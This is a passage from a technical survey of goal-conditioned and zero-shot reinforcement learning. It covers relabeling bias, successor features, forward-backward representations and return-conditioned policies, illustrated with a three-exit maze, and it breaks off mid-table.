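P(g | s, a) is the chance that the algorithm will pick g, judged before the result of the action is known, and P(g | s′) is the same chance once the agent has landed in s′. The Bellman equation needs an average over the true dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), but relabeling multiplies these probabilities by P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a), which is above 1 for results that made g more likely. If the action has only one possible result, this fraction is 1 and the bias disappears. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) derives a fuller version that includes the agent's original goal and the time remaining.

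To see the effect, add a trapdoor at the centre of the maze that drops the agent at one of the three exits at random. For an agent that wants water, the trapdoor is worth 1/3 and walking right is worth 0.9. Take nine drops, one for each combination of requested exit and actual exit, and relabel each of them eight times. The buffer now has 27 entries for the trapdoor with the goal "water":

- 3 original entries, of which 1 is a success
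- 24 relabeled entries, all of them successes

The estimated value is 25/27, or 0.93, so the agent chooses the trapdoor and gets the water only a third of the time. With four relabeled copies instead of eight, the estimate would be 0.87, and the agent would keep walking.

Blier and Ollivier tested a similar action, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Agents trained with relabeling learned to always choose it. In a simulated driving task by Schramm and colleagues, an agent trained this way learned to run red lights. These agents may be pursuing exactly the goal they were given, but they misjudge the risk, so the failure is one of skill.

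### Correcting the bias

An early proposal, *ARCHER* (2018), changes the rewards on relabeled data to offset the overestimate. Schramm and colleagues instead correct the cause by giving each transition a weight. They draw a share α of the substitute goals at random from all possible goals, so that the data include failures, and use the weight:

W = P(g | s, a) / [α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′)]

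In the trapdoor example with α at one half, two thirds of the drops with the substitute goal "water" end at the water. These each get a weight of 0.5, and the others each get a weight of 2. This makes the weighted success rate 1/3, the correct value. In practice, a network has to learn the probabilities.

This correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75% in a simulation where a robot throws a ball that wind may blow off course. It did as well as ordinary relabeling on robot-arm tasks without randomness. It needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations, and its guarantee holds only if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

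Two other corrections avoid the biased update. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) uses the states the agent later reaches to estimate how likely each goal is after a given action, much as contrastive training does, and combines this with ordinary Q-learning on the original goals. Blier and Ollivier calculate the reward's average contribution exactly instead of waiting for the agent to find the reward. Their method is unbiased but noisier, and it failed on the pushing task that ordinary relabeling solves.

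### Imitating relabeled runs

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) trains a goal-conditioned policy without a value function. Its method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, treats every run as a demonstration of how to reach the states it visited. The agent pursues a goal, relabels the run with the states it reached, and trains its policy to predict the action taken from the current state, the relabeled goal and the number of steps remaining. It then repeats the process with the new policy. A run of 50 steps provides 1,225 examples, one for each pair of an earlier and a later state. Other methods relabel with the total reward obtained, which produces return-conditioned policies.

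The method is simpler and more stable than value learning, and Ghosh and colleagues report that it did better on several simulated robot tasks. They also prove that perfect imitation gives the best possible policy if the environment is deterministic and the data include every action in every situation. Policies are judged here only by whether they are at the goal when time runs out, with no credit for arriving early.

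Chance also causes errors in this method. Suppose an agent in the maze with the trapdoor starts by choosing equally often among the trapdoor and the three corridors, and never turns back. Of the runs that end at the water, three quarters went right and one quarter used the trapdoor. An agent that imitates them will use the trapdoor a quarter of the time when asked for water, and will succeed in 83% of attempts. An agent with accurate values would go right every time. Repeating the cycle does not help if the designer requests the three exits equally often, because the new policy still uses the trapdoor in a quarter of all runs and the next batch of data has the same proportions.

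Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain such failures by splitting the method into two steps. Imitation first pools the actions taken in a state, whatever the goal was at the time, into one average policy β(a|s). It then reweights those actions by how well they serve the goal:

π(a|s, g) ∝ β(a|s) Q(s, a, g)

Here Q is the value of the action if the agent follows the average policy afterwards. The reweighting improves on the average policy, but it may recover less than the averaging lost. In the paper's two-task example, one round of imitation made the policies about 13% worse, and the paper proves that further rounds can make a policy steadily worse. Larger networks and more data do not solve this. The risk is greatest when different goals need different actions in the same states.

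Imitation also has difficulty combining runs. Suppose one recorded run goes from the left corridor to the centre and then down, and another goes from the centre to the right exit. Q-learning can join them, because the value of stepping to the centre depends on the best action available there. The imitator has no example of going from the left corridor to the right exit, so it would have to generalize to make that trip.

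Xu and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning on relabeled data in simulated robot tasks. After 20 training steps, an adapted imitation method succeeded 1.5% of the time, while reinforcement learning succeeded 29.1% of the time with relabeling and 22.8% without it. On these tasks, imitating the relabeled runs was therefore less effective than reinforcement learning that didn't use them.

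## Successor features: predictions that can be scored under any reward

A network that takes the goal as an input has to estimate how each new goal changes the value of every action. An agent with successor features replaces part of that estimate with arithmetic, multiplying its learned predictions by the weights the user supplies.

### From counting states to predicting features

The idea comes from the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy, it records how often the agent is expected to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. Suppose an agent in the three-exit maze always heads for the apple and moves left from the centre. Counting from the first cell it reaches, it makes 1 visit to the left corridor and 0.9 discounted visits to the left exit. The value of moving left is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for entering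 that state. If the designer changes the rewards, the counts remain correct and only the sum needs recalculating.

A count for every state is impractical in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, φ(s, a, s′), a short list of numbers that describes what happens in one transition. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

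r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The weights w specify the goal. In the maze, φ lists the apples and water the agent receives, so w = (1, 0) means "apples only", (0, 1) means "water only" and (1, 1) means "both equally".

Putting this reward into the definition of a policy's value gives:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …]

= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w

= ψ^π(s, a) · w

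The weights come out of the average because they are the same at every step. What remains, ψ^π(s, a), is the vector of successor features. It depends on the dynamics and the policy π but not on w, and it has its own Bellman equation:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γ ψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

The features replace the reward, and the policy's own next action replaces the maximum over actions. Any method that learns values can therefore learn ψ, one feature at a time. Each component of ψ resembles a Horde demon whose reward is a feature, but w can combine the components in any proportion.

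The user can state w directly, or the agent can work it out from examples. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which fits w by linear regression on the features of some states labelled with the new reward. In the maze, visiting the left and right exits once each would be enough, because the reward at each exit is one of the two weights.

### Generalized policy improvement

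The product ψ · w gives the value of an old policy under a new goal. The agent still needs a good policy for that goal, and Barreto and colleagues construct one by generalized policy improvement (GPI). The agent stores ψ for several policies, usually ones it learned for earlier goals. In each state, it computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

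π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

Here i runs over the stored policies. If none of the estimated values is wrong by more than ε, the GPI theorem states:

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

Qᵢ is the true value of stored policy i under the new goal. From any state, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the value estimates. If those errors are at most ε, the penalty is at most 20ε when the discount is 0.9 and 200ε when it is 0.99.

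If the estimates are exact, an agent that takes the highest-rated action and then follows the policy behind that rating gets the predicted return. Choosing again at each later state cannot lower that return, because continuing with the same policy is always an option, and it can raise the return if different policies are best in different states.

This theorem compares the agent only with its own past policies, which may all be poor at the new goal. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy. If each stored policy is optimal for its own weights wⱼ, then:

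Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] × (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Q* is the best possible value, φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new task's weights and those of a task the agent trained on. An agent that has already solved a task with very similar weights is therefore guaranteed to get close to the best possible value on the new one.

### What happens in the maze

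Suppose the agent has learned an apple policy and a water policy, and has exact successor features for both. At the centre they are:

| First move | ψ, apple policy | ψ, water policy | Highest value for w = (1, 1) | Return for walking straight out, w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.729) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | (0.729, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Down | (0.729, 0) | (0, 0.729) | 0.729 | 1.44 |

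The agent adapts immediately when the reward changes from "apples only" to "water only". With w = (0, 1), moving right under the water policy has a value of 0.9, and no other move has a value above 0.729, so the agent goes right and collects the best possible return.

The agent chooses badly when the reward is swapped to "both equally". It values moving down at only 0.729 because both stored policies would turn back from the bottom corridor. The apple policy could collect 0.8 of an apple there immediately, but a whole apple two steps later is worth 0.81 after discounting. The agent therefore leaves by the left or right exit and collects 0.9, the same as if it had ignored the new goal, although 1.44 was available.

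The GPI theorem still holds, since neither stored policy collects more than 0.9 from the centre. The second theorem also holds, but its bound is too loose to be useful here. The nearest trained weights are a distance of 1 away and the longest feature vector has length 1.13, so the bound allows a loss of up to 22.6 in a maze where no return exceeds 1.6.

The failure is limited to the choice at the centre. In the bottom corridor, the successor features predict that one more step brings (0.8, 0.8), worth 1.6, so the agent would take that step if it started there. At the centre, GPI computes each value as if the agent will go back to an old policy after one move. If the agent did move down, GPI would lead it to the bottom exit, for a return of 1.44. Learning the successor features of this combined policy and applying GPI again would correct the choice, but that requires further training.

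The skill did not fully transfer, even though the features could express the new reward, the dynamics had not changed and every prediction was exact. Changing w changes how the agent scores its stored policies, but those policies still lead to the goals they were trained on.

### Navigation and robot-arm experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world of four rooms with 12 objects of three types. The agent had to reach a goal region, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers set a new task by drawing a new reward between −1 and 1 for each type of object. They did this for 250 tasks. The agent stored its successor features at the end of each task and started learning a new set.

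Its average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies but has no successor features. That method scored about twice as much as Q-learning restarted for each task. Without GPI, the agent with successor features started ahead of the policy-reuse method but later levelled off at the same performance, so most of the lasting advantage came from GPI. These scores include what the agents learned during each task, so they don't measure the effect of changing w alone.

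The robot-arm experiment is closer to a goal swap. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets, and the agents trained on only four of them. As the agent with successor features practised reaching one target, it improved on all the others, including the eight test targets. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so throughout training it was learning how close each policy would bring the arm to the test targets, and it lacked only the policies for reaching them.

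### Rewards that the features cannot express

Some goals' rewards are not weighted sums of the features. In the maze, "both or nothing" might give a reward of 1 at the bottom exit and 0 at the other two. For the left and right exits to give 0, both weights must be 0, but then the bottom exit also gives 0.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to such goals. Let r be the new reward function, rᵢ one that the features can express, and rⱼ the reward functions of the stored policies. The loss is then at most:

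[2/(1 − γ)] × (‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

Here ‖·‖ is the largest difference between two reward functions over all states and actions. The first term accounts for the loss from replacing the real goal with one the features can express. For "both or nothing", weights of about 0.38 each come closest, with an error of about 0.38 at every exit. With these weights, an agent that had also stored a policy for "both equally" would choose the bottom exit even though it misjudged the reward. An agent with only the apple and water policies would leave by the left or right exit and get nothing.

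The same paper uses the rewards of a few base tasks as the features, which makes them simpler to choose. Each component of ψ is then an ordinary value, the reward that one task's policy would receive on another task. The agent can learn these values from actual rewards while it is still learning to predict the rewards. Learning general features and their successor features together had proved unstable because the prediction targets changed whenever the features did.

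The researchers tested this in a three-dimensional room that the agent saw through a first-person camera. The room held four types of object, and each of the four base tasks rewarded the agent for collecting one type. On new tasks, the agent learned only w and performed well almost immediately. Agents that had to learn a new value function took far longer, although on some tasks they eventually caught up or did better.

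The agent also coped with tasks that penalized some objects, although it had met only positive rewards in training. GPI can produce behaviour that none of the stored policies has, as in the maze with w = (−1, −1). There, the apple and water policies would each walk out and score −0.9. In every corridor, turning back has a value of −0.81 and stepping into the exit has a value of −1 or worse, so the agent keeps turning back, never leaves, and scores 0, the best possible result.

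An agent can behave badly even when its features can express every reward. Barreto and colleagues give the example of base tasks that only penalize collecting objects. The rewards for these tasks span the same goals as before, but standing still is optimal for all of them. An agent whose stored policies all stand still has little useful behaviour to combine when a user asks it to collect something. Conversely, when the researchers used base tasks that could not give the third and fourth object types different rewards, performance fell on some tasks but generally not by much.

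### One network for many policies

Borsa and colleagues replaced the collection of stored policies with a single network, ψ(s, a, z). The extra input z is a weight vector that stands for a policy, the one that is optimal when the goal is z. The value of following that policy under goal w is:

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

These are universal successor features. The agent can apply GPI over any set of z. The method becomes a universal value function approximator with a particular structure if the set contains only the new w, and the original form of GPI if it contains only the training weights.

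The network can learn about policies for goals the agent has never been given, because every recorded transition includes φ, from which the agent can compute the reward under any weights. An agent that had visited the bottom exit while learning to fetch apples could use that experience to learn the policy for z = (1, 1). Under GPI, moving down would then have a value of 1.44. This extends all-goals updating from goals that are places to goals that are weighted combinations of features.

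Borsa and colleagues illustrate the gain with a problem much like the maze. A traveller can go straight to the best coffee shop or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to search for places that serve both. The agents trained on two tasks, "coffee only" and "food only". The policies for those tasks never search, so GPI over the two was suboptimal for most mixed preferences, even with exact successor features. An agent with universal successor features trained on the same two tasks but also learned about policies for randomly chosen weights, and it quickly came close to the optimum.

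Using the new weights as z removes the distance term from the bound, but the network's predictions may be poor for a z unlike those in training. This happened in the three-dimensional room, again with four training tasks. GPI over the four training policies did better than using the new weights alone. Adding the new weights to GPI's set sometimes made its performance worse, especially on tasks with negative rewards. After the network was trained on a wider spread of z, using the new weights alone did almost as well as GPI. All these versions beat ordinary universal value function approximators.

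### Choosing which policies to learn

The distance bound suggests storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already stored, as Barreto and colleagues proposed in 2016. This saves memory, but distance is a crude guide to whether behaviour should change. In the maze, with the weight on apples fixed at 1, moving left from the centre is optimal until the weight on water reaches 0.25, and moving down is then optimal until it reaches 4. An agent that starts at the centre would therefore gain nothing from storing separate policies for water weights of 1 and 3.

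*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) presents an algorithm for building a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible w. Researchers who study agents with several objectives call this a convex coverage set. The algorithm builds the set by choosing which weights to train on next, and the paper proves that GPI over such a set is optimal for every reward that is linear in the features. The paper considers non-negative weights that add up to 1. For those weights, three policies are enough from the centre of the maze, one for each exit.

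In special cases, the number of policies needed can be known in advance. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, show that n policies are enough for n features if each policy collects its own feature and no other. They train each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on all the others. The result requires deterministic dynamics and features that the agent can collect independently. The maze does not meet the second condition, because its bottom exit provides apples and water together. The result also covers only undiscounted total reward, so it treats a slow route as equal to a fast one.

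### When learned features collapse

Designers can choose the features by hand if they know what users will care about. An agent that sees only camera images usually has to learn them, and the obvious way of doing so can fail completely. It adjusts φ and ψ together to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

½ ‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖²

In *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove that the network can reduce this loss to zero by giving every state the same features. For example, with a discount of 0.9, it could set every feature to 0.1 and every successor feature to 1, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = 0. The predictions would then have no error, but they would be useless for choosing actions because every action would have the same value whatever the weights. Chua and colleagues also observed this problem, called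 representation collapse, in a small two-room world, where the successor features of different states became nearly identical during training.

Their remedy uses the rewards, which do differ between states. It has two losses:

- ½ [r − φ(s′) · w]² trains the weights to predict the reward. The features stay fixed in this step, because when most rewards are zero the network could otherwise reduce the loss by shrinking all the features towards zero.
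- ½ [r + γ max ψ(s′, a′, w) · w − ψ(s, a, w) · w]² trains the features and successor features. This is the usual Q-learning loss with ψ · w as the value.

Constant features cannot satisfy both. In tests with images from grid worlds, three-dimensional rooms and simulated running robots, the method did as well as or better than earlier remedies, such as training the network to reconstruct its input images. In one test, two rooms had slippery floors, so a random action sometimes replaced the one the agent chose. When this happened at least 30% of the time, this was the only successor-feature method in the test that learned the second of two tasks.

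These agents kept learning after each change of task, so the tests show faster relearning but provide little evidence about zero-shot goal swaps. The second loss also depends on ψ only through the product ψ · w. If w stayed at (1, 0) throughout the maze training, the loss would be the same whatever the network predicted about water. Preventing collapse therefore does not ensure accurate predictions for a goal unlike those in training. Forward-backward representations, another approach, learn features without using a task's reward.

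### When the surroundings change

Successor features summarize whole paths, so a change in the dynamics can make them wrong. If someone blocks the left corridor of the maze, the apple policy's prediction for moving left is still (0.9, 0), and the agent will keep trying to go that way. The weights are still correct, but the agent has to relearn ψ for every stored policy that used the corridor. Changing the features makes all the stored predictions out of date.

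Chua and colleagues included changes of this kind in their tests. In one grid world, they moved the gap in a dividing wall from the bottom to the top and the goal to the opposite corner. Their agent did at least as well as the alternatives, but all the agents trained for a million steps on each layout.

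## One representation for every reward

An agent with successor features can optimize only the rewards that its features express, which ruled out "both or nothing" in the three-exit maze. Predicting which states the agent will visit avoids this limit, because any reward function assigns a number to each state. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, showed how to make such predictions for many policies at once, and how to use those predictions to get the best policy for a new reward without planning.

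### The successor measure

The successor measure of a policy π gives the discounted time that the agent can expect to spend in any set of states X, after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

M^π(s, a, X) = Pr(s₁ in X) + γ Pr(s₂ in X) + γ² Pr(s₃ in X) + …

Here s₁ is the first state the agent reaches, s₂ the second, and so on. The successor measure extends Dayan's successor representation to continuous environments, where an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. If a policy takes the agent straight out through the bottom exit of the maze, moving down from the centre has a successor measure of 1 for the bottom corridor, 0.9 for the bottom exit and 0 everywhere else.

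As with Dayan's counts, multiplying by the rewards and adding up over all later states, s⁺, gives an action's value:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s⁺) r(s⁺)

A table of M would need as many entries as Kaelbling's table of distances, and it would cover only one policy.

### The forward-backward factorization

Touati and Ollivier replace the table with two networks, which together form a forward-backward representation:

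- The forward network, F(s, a, z), takes a state, an action and a list of d numbers, z, that stands for a policy. It returns d numbers that summarize where the agent will go if it takes the action and then follows that policy.
- The backward network, B(s⁺), takes a single state and returns d numbers that summarize how an agent can get there. It has no policy input.

Their dot product approximates the successor measure, relative to how common each state is in the training data, ρ(s⁺):

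M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) × ρ(s⁺)

In state s, the policy for z takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This definition is circular because F predicts the results of a policy that depends on F, so training has to make F and the policy agree.

When a user supplies a reward function r, the agent computes one list of numbers from it:

z_r = average of B(s) r(s) over the training data

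It then follows the policy for z_r. If the goal is to reach a single state g, z is simply B(g).

Substituting the factorization into the formula for Q shows why this works. The sum of B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺) r(s⁺) over all states is z_r, so under reward r the policy for any z has the value F(s, a, z) · z_r. When z = z_r, the policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which is the policy's own value for that action. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is optimal. This holds for every bounded reward function.

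For a small example, let B take only the exit as its input and suppose the three exits are equally common in the data. With d = 3, B can return a 3 in the exit's own position and 0 elsewhere. Then z is just the list of rewards at the left, right and bottom exits, and F is the list of discounted visits to them. At the centre:

| Goal | z | F for moving down | Value of moving down | Best value of another move |
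|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples only | (1, 0, 0.8) | (0.73, 0, 0) | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Both equally | (1, 1, 1.6) | (0, 0, 0.9) | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Both or nothing | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The agent makes the best move in all three cases, including the two where an agent with only an apple policy and a water policy failed. The prediction for moving down changes with z. Under "apples only" the agent would turn back from the bottom corridor, and under the other two goals it would continue to the exit.

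### Training without a reward

Training needs only recorded transitions, with no rewards attached. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random z and a recorded transition from s to s′ by action a.
2. Draw an unrelated state s⁺ from the data.
3. Find the action a′ that the current policy for z would take in s′.
4. Adjust F and B to reduce [F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F(s′, a′, z) · B(s⁺)]² − 2 F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

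The last term raises the product for the state the agent reached next. The squared term stops the product from growing everywhere and makes the prediction from s agree with the discounted prediction from s′. Slowly updated copies of the networks supply the second product, as is common in Q-learning. An extra loss keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and equal in scale.

Every transition reaches some state, so the agent learns from every step, and it can reuse one transition for any number of values of z. The training resembles contrastive learning, except that the loss evaluates the policy for each z separately instead of averaging over the policies that produced the data.

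### What a finite z discards

Any finite environment has an exact representation if d is larger than the number of state-action pairs. In practice that d would be enormous, so Touati and Ollivier use an approximation. If the error in F · B averages at most ε, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With a discount γ of 0.9, this bound is 30ε times the largest reward.

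A smaller d loses all information about some rewards. Suppose d is 2 in the maze and B returns (1, 0) for the left exit, (0, 1) for the right and (0.8, 0.8) for the bottom. A reward of 1 at the bottom exit and −0.8 at the other two gives z = (0, 0). Every action gets a value of 0, although moving down is best.

Touati and Ollivier expect training to keep the long-range structure of an environment and blur local detail. In a grid of four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and the blur was much weaker with d = 75. Some environments need few numbers. On a ring of n cells, the sine and cosine of the agent's position are enough to reach any cell. About 100 numbers were enough to navigate to 148 positions in Ms. Pac-Man, where the method matched goal-conditioned Q-learning with hindsight relabeling.

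The same agents could also take goals that a network trained to reach single states cannot accept. To make the agent reach g while avoiding a place h, the user sets z to B(g) minus a multiple of B(h). To make it reach the nearer of two places, the user sets z to the sum of their B values. The paper shows successful paths for such tasks but gives no success rates.

### The 2023 comparison

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested the idea more systematically. They compared forward-backward representations with ten kinds of successor features that differed in how the agent learned them. The 13 tasks covered a maze and three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. All but one of the methods learned from the same three datasets, which exploration algorithms had collected. The remaining method could use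 only its own dataset. The agents received each new reward as 10,000 labelled states or, in the maze, as a target position.

The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, trained separately on each reward with the same data. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the best dataset. Successor features based on the Laplacian, which give similar values to states that follow each other, came second with 74%. No other method did consistently well.

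The maze shows why the choice of features mattered. Features that amounted to the agent's x and y coordinates described its state perfectly, but a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, not reaching a particular point in the middle.

All the environments were deterministic and fairly small. Later work has also narrowed the method's lead. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that repeated Bellman updates make successor measures difficult to learn. It finds that features learned with a simpler objective are competitive. That objective is to predict the next state's features while keeping the features from collapsing.

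### Humanoids in simulation and on hardware

Researchers now often call such agents behavioural foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines these as models that produce near-optimal policies for any reward in a given system, with little or no extra computation.

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. Random exploration mostly makes the body fall, so they added about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. Averaging B over a recording gives a z for that motion. A discriminator network learns to distinguish states in the recording from states visited by the policy for the same z, and the policy receives a bonus when the two are hard to tell apart.

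Without retraining, the model scored 61% as high as TD3 agents trained separately on each of 45 rewards. It reached 48% of 50 target poses, compared with 98% for TD3, and tracked 83% of the motions held out of training. A version with 288 million parameters, over ten times as many, scored 72% as high as TD3 on the rewards and reached 66% of the poses. Inferring z and running the policy took about 12 seconds per task, including the time to compute the rewards.

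*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a physical robot, the Unitree G1. The researchers trained the model in simulation with randomly varied masses, friction and sensor noise, and gave the policy a history of recent observations so it could adapt. On the real robot, one model tracked dances, held poses and followed rewards for speed, arm height and crouching. Summing the rewards for walking backwards and raising the arms made the robot do both. These hardware tests were demonstrations and were not scored.

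In simulation, Li and colleagues measured how much these changes reduced performance compared with an idealized version that had full information and fixed physics. Tracking was 2.5% worse, pose reaching 11% worse and reward tasks 26% worse. They suggest that sparse rewards leave less room for error and that the varied physics make z harder to infer. Repeating the inference with a different random sample of states sometimes gave a much worse policy for the same reward.

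Searching for a better z can also help when conditions change. With an extra 4 kg on its torso, the robot balanced on one leg for less than 5 seconds. A search in simulation found a z that let it balance for more than 15 seconds, with all the networks unchanged.

### When the agent computes the wrong z

Two methods from 2026 correct z for ordinary rewards. Averaging B(s) r(s) amounts to fitting the reward function by least squares over the training data, so the fit is best where the data are dense, which may not be where the reward is high. If 99% of the recorded states have a low reward, a fit can have a small total error and still get the few high-reward states wrong.

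*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) reweights the data by how often the policy for a candidate z would visit each state. The forward-backward product already estimates this, so the networks need no further training. The method adjusts z to raise the estimated return, with penalties that keep z near its starting value. On 16 simulated control tasks, the average score rose from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%.

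In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this kind of gain on nine harder navigation and object-handling tasks, where the reweighting method succeeded 40.2% of the time and the plain average 40.8%. Their own method starts from the least-squares z and widens the gap between the fitted rewards of good and bad states, while staying close to the original fit. It raised success to 44.8%. When the features were learned with TD-JEPA instead, it raised success from 32.6% to 45.3%.

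In one maze, increasing the number of features from 50 to 500 cut the success rate of least squares from 74% to 9%, while the corrected z still succeeded 80% of the time. Both ways of computing z used the same networks, so the agent trained with 500 features had the skill to reach those goals, and its failures came from translating the reward into z. A poor score after a goal swap can therefore reflect an error in how the new goal was given to the agent rather than a missing skill.

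### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

An agent that can optimise every reward still can't be given every goal. Suppose a user wants the agent to leave the maze by each of its three exits a third of the time. No reward function makes this the only optimal behaviour, because always using the exit with the highest return earns at least as much. Exploring as evenly as possible and matching the range of a person's behaviour present the same problem. These goals depend on the whole pattern of visits, which a sum of rewards over those visits can't capture.

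A forward-backward agent normally takes the highest-valued action every time, so its policies may not include the random ones that these objectives require. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for randomness during training. The length of z then sets how random the policy is, from uniformly random at length 0 to almost deterministic at a length close to 1.

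The simple formula for z no longer applies to these objectives, so the agent tries many values of z and estimates the visits each would produce. In a toy environment with 1,024 candidates, the best policy scored 0.90 on pure exploration, versus 0.37 for the ordinary method with the same search. On ordinary rewards the two did about equally well. Bagatella and colleagues prove that for any differentiable objective, some z comes arbitrarily close to the optimum, but they note that a guarantee for all random policies requires a z with infinitely many entries.

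### Where skill still depends on training

The optimality proof assumes that F and B are accurate for every z, but training samples only some values, and most methods draw them evenly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show why this wastes effort. An agent can vary its behaviour in relatively few directions of the feature space, and in a high-dimensional space a random z is nearly perpendicular to all of them, so good and bad policies earn almost the same return. If the range of possible behaviour stays the same, going from 50 to 1,000 dimensions makes the typical difference in return about 4.5 times smaller.

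Bendib and colleagues' remedy is to take short stretches of recorded behaviour, compute the z that would reward each one most, and train on similar values. Scores rose by 20% on average, and mixing evenly drawn values back in generally lowered them. The agent's skill then depends more openly on which training goals are chosen. They argue that the tasks people set in practice also resemble behaviour the body can produce, but accept that their method may neglect feasible behaviour that is rare in the data.

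Touati and colleagues concede that no method of this kind will cover tasks too different from the recorded actions, and Asadulaev and colleagues say the same of correcting z. Even a broad dataset may not be enough. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline version of their humanoid agent, without the motion-capture bonus, on all 30 million transitions that the original had generated, and it did substantially worse. They take this as evidence for letting the agent act during training, with human motion to guide it.

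The humanoid policy maximizes F · z plus a bonus for human-like movement, so it no longer meets the condition in the proof, and a reward for unusual movement has to compete with the bonus. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model has trouble with movements on the ground and others far from the recordings. They argue that reward functions usually don't specify how to move, and that human motion supplies the missing detail. In their study with 50 human raters, the model completed the reward tasks about as often as TD3 did, despite its lower scores. Raters judged the model more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%.

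This is a good reply for a user who wants ordinary walking or jumping, but not for one who wants a movement that people rarely make. Even for rare movements, though, scores may underestimate what the model can do. When Tu and colleagues corrected z for a humanoid model trained this way, scores improved on 42 of 45 rewards, with crawling among the largest gains.

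## Policies conditioned on the return to be achieved

A forward-backward agent accepts almost any reward function, but its training relies on repeated Bellman updates, which are hard to keep accurate. Return-conditioned policies avoid these updates by learning to imitate past runs. This makes training simpler, but the goal is usually only a single number, the return to be achieved.

### Rewards as inputs

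In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed swapping the roles of actions and returns in a value function. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the network takes a state, a desired return and a time limit, and predicts the action. It is trained by hindsight relabeling, with returns in place of goals. Every stretch of a past run shows how to get a certain return within a certain time, so a single run of 1,000 steps provides about half a million training examples.

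*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. It uses a behaviour function, B(a, s, R, h), which is the fraction of recorded stretches that began with action a, among those that start in state s, last h steps and bring a return of R. A neural network learns to approximate this fraction, so it can also respond to requests that no recorded stretch matches exactly. The agent then acts on new requests, adds the results to its record and trains again.

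Kumar, Peng and Levine independently developed much the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues applied the idea to offline learning with a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models. The transformer reads the return still to come, the state and the action for each of the most recent steps of a run, then predicts the next action. *RvS* (2021) treats these methods and goal-conditioned imitation as one family, in which the requested outcome may be a state or a return.

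### One round of training and one test

Suppose the record from the three-exit maze contains one walk to each exit, and the reward is "apples only". Each step becomes a training example, labelled with the discounted apples still to come:

| State | Return still to come | Action to predict |
|---|---|---|
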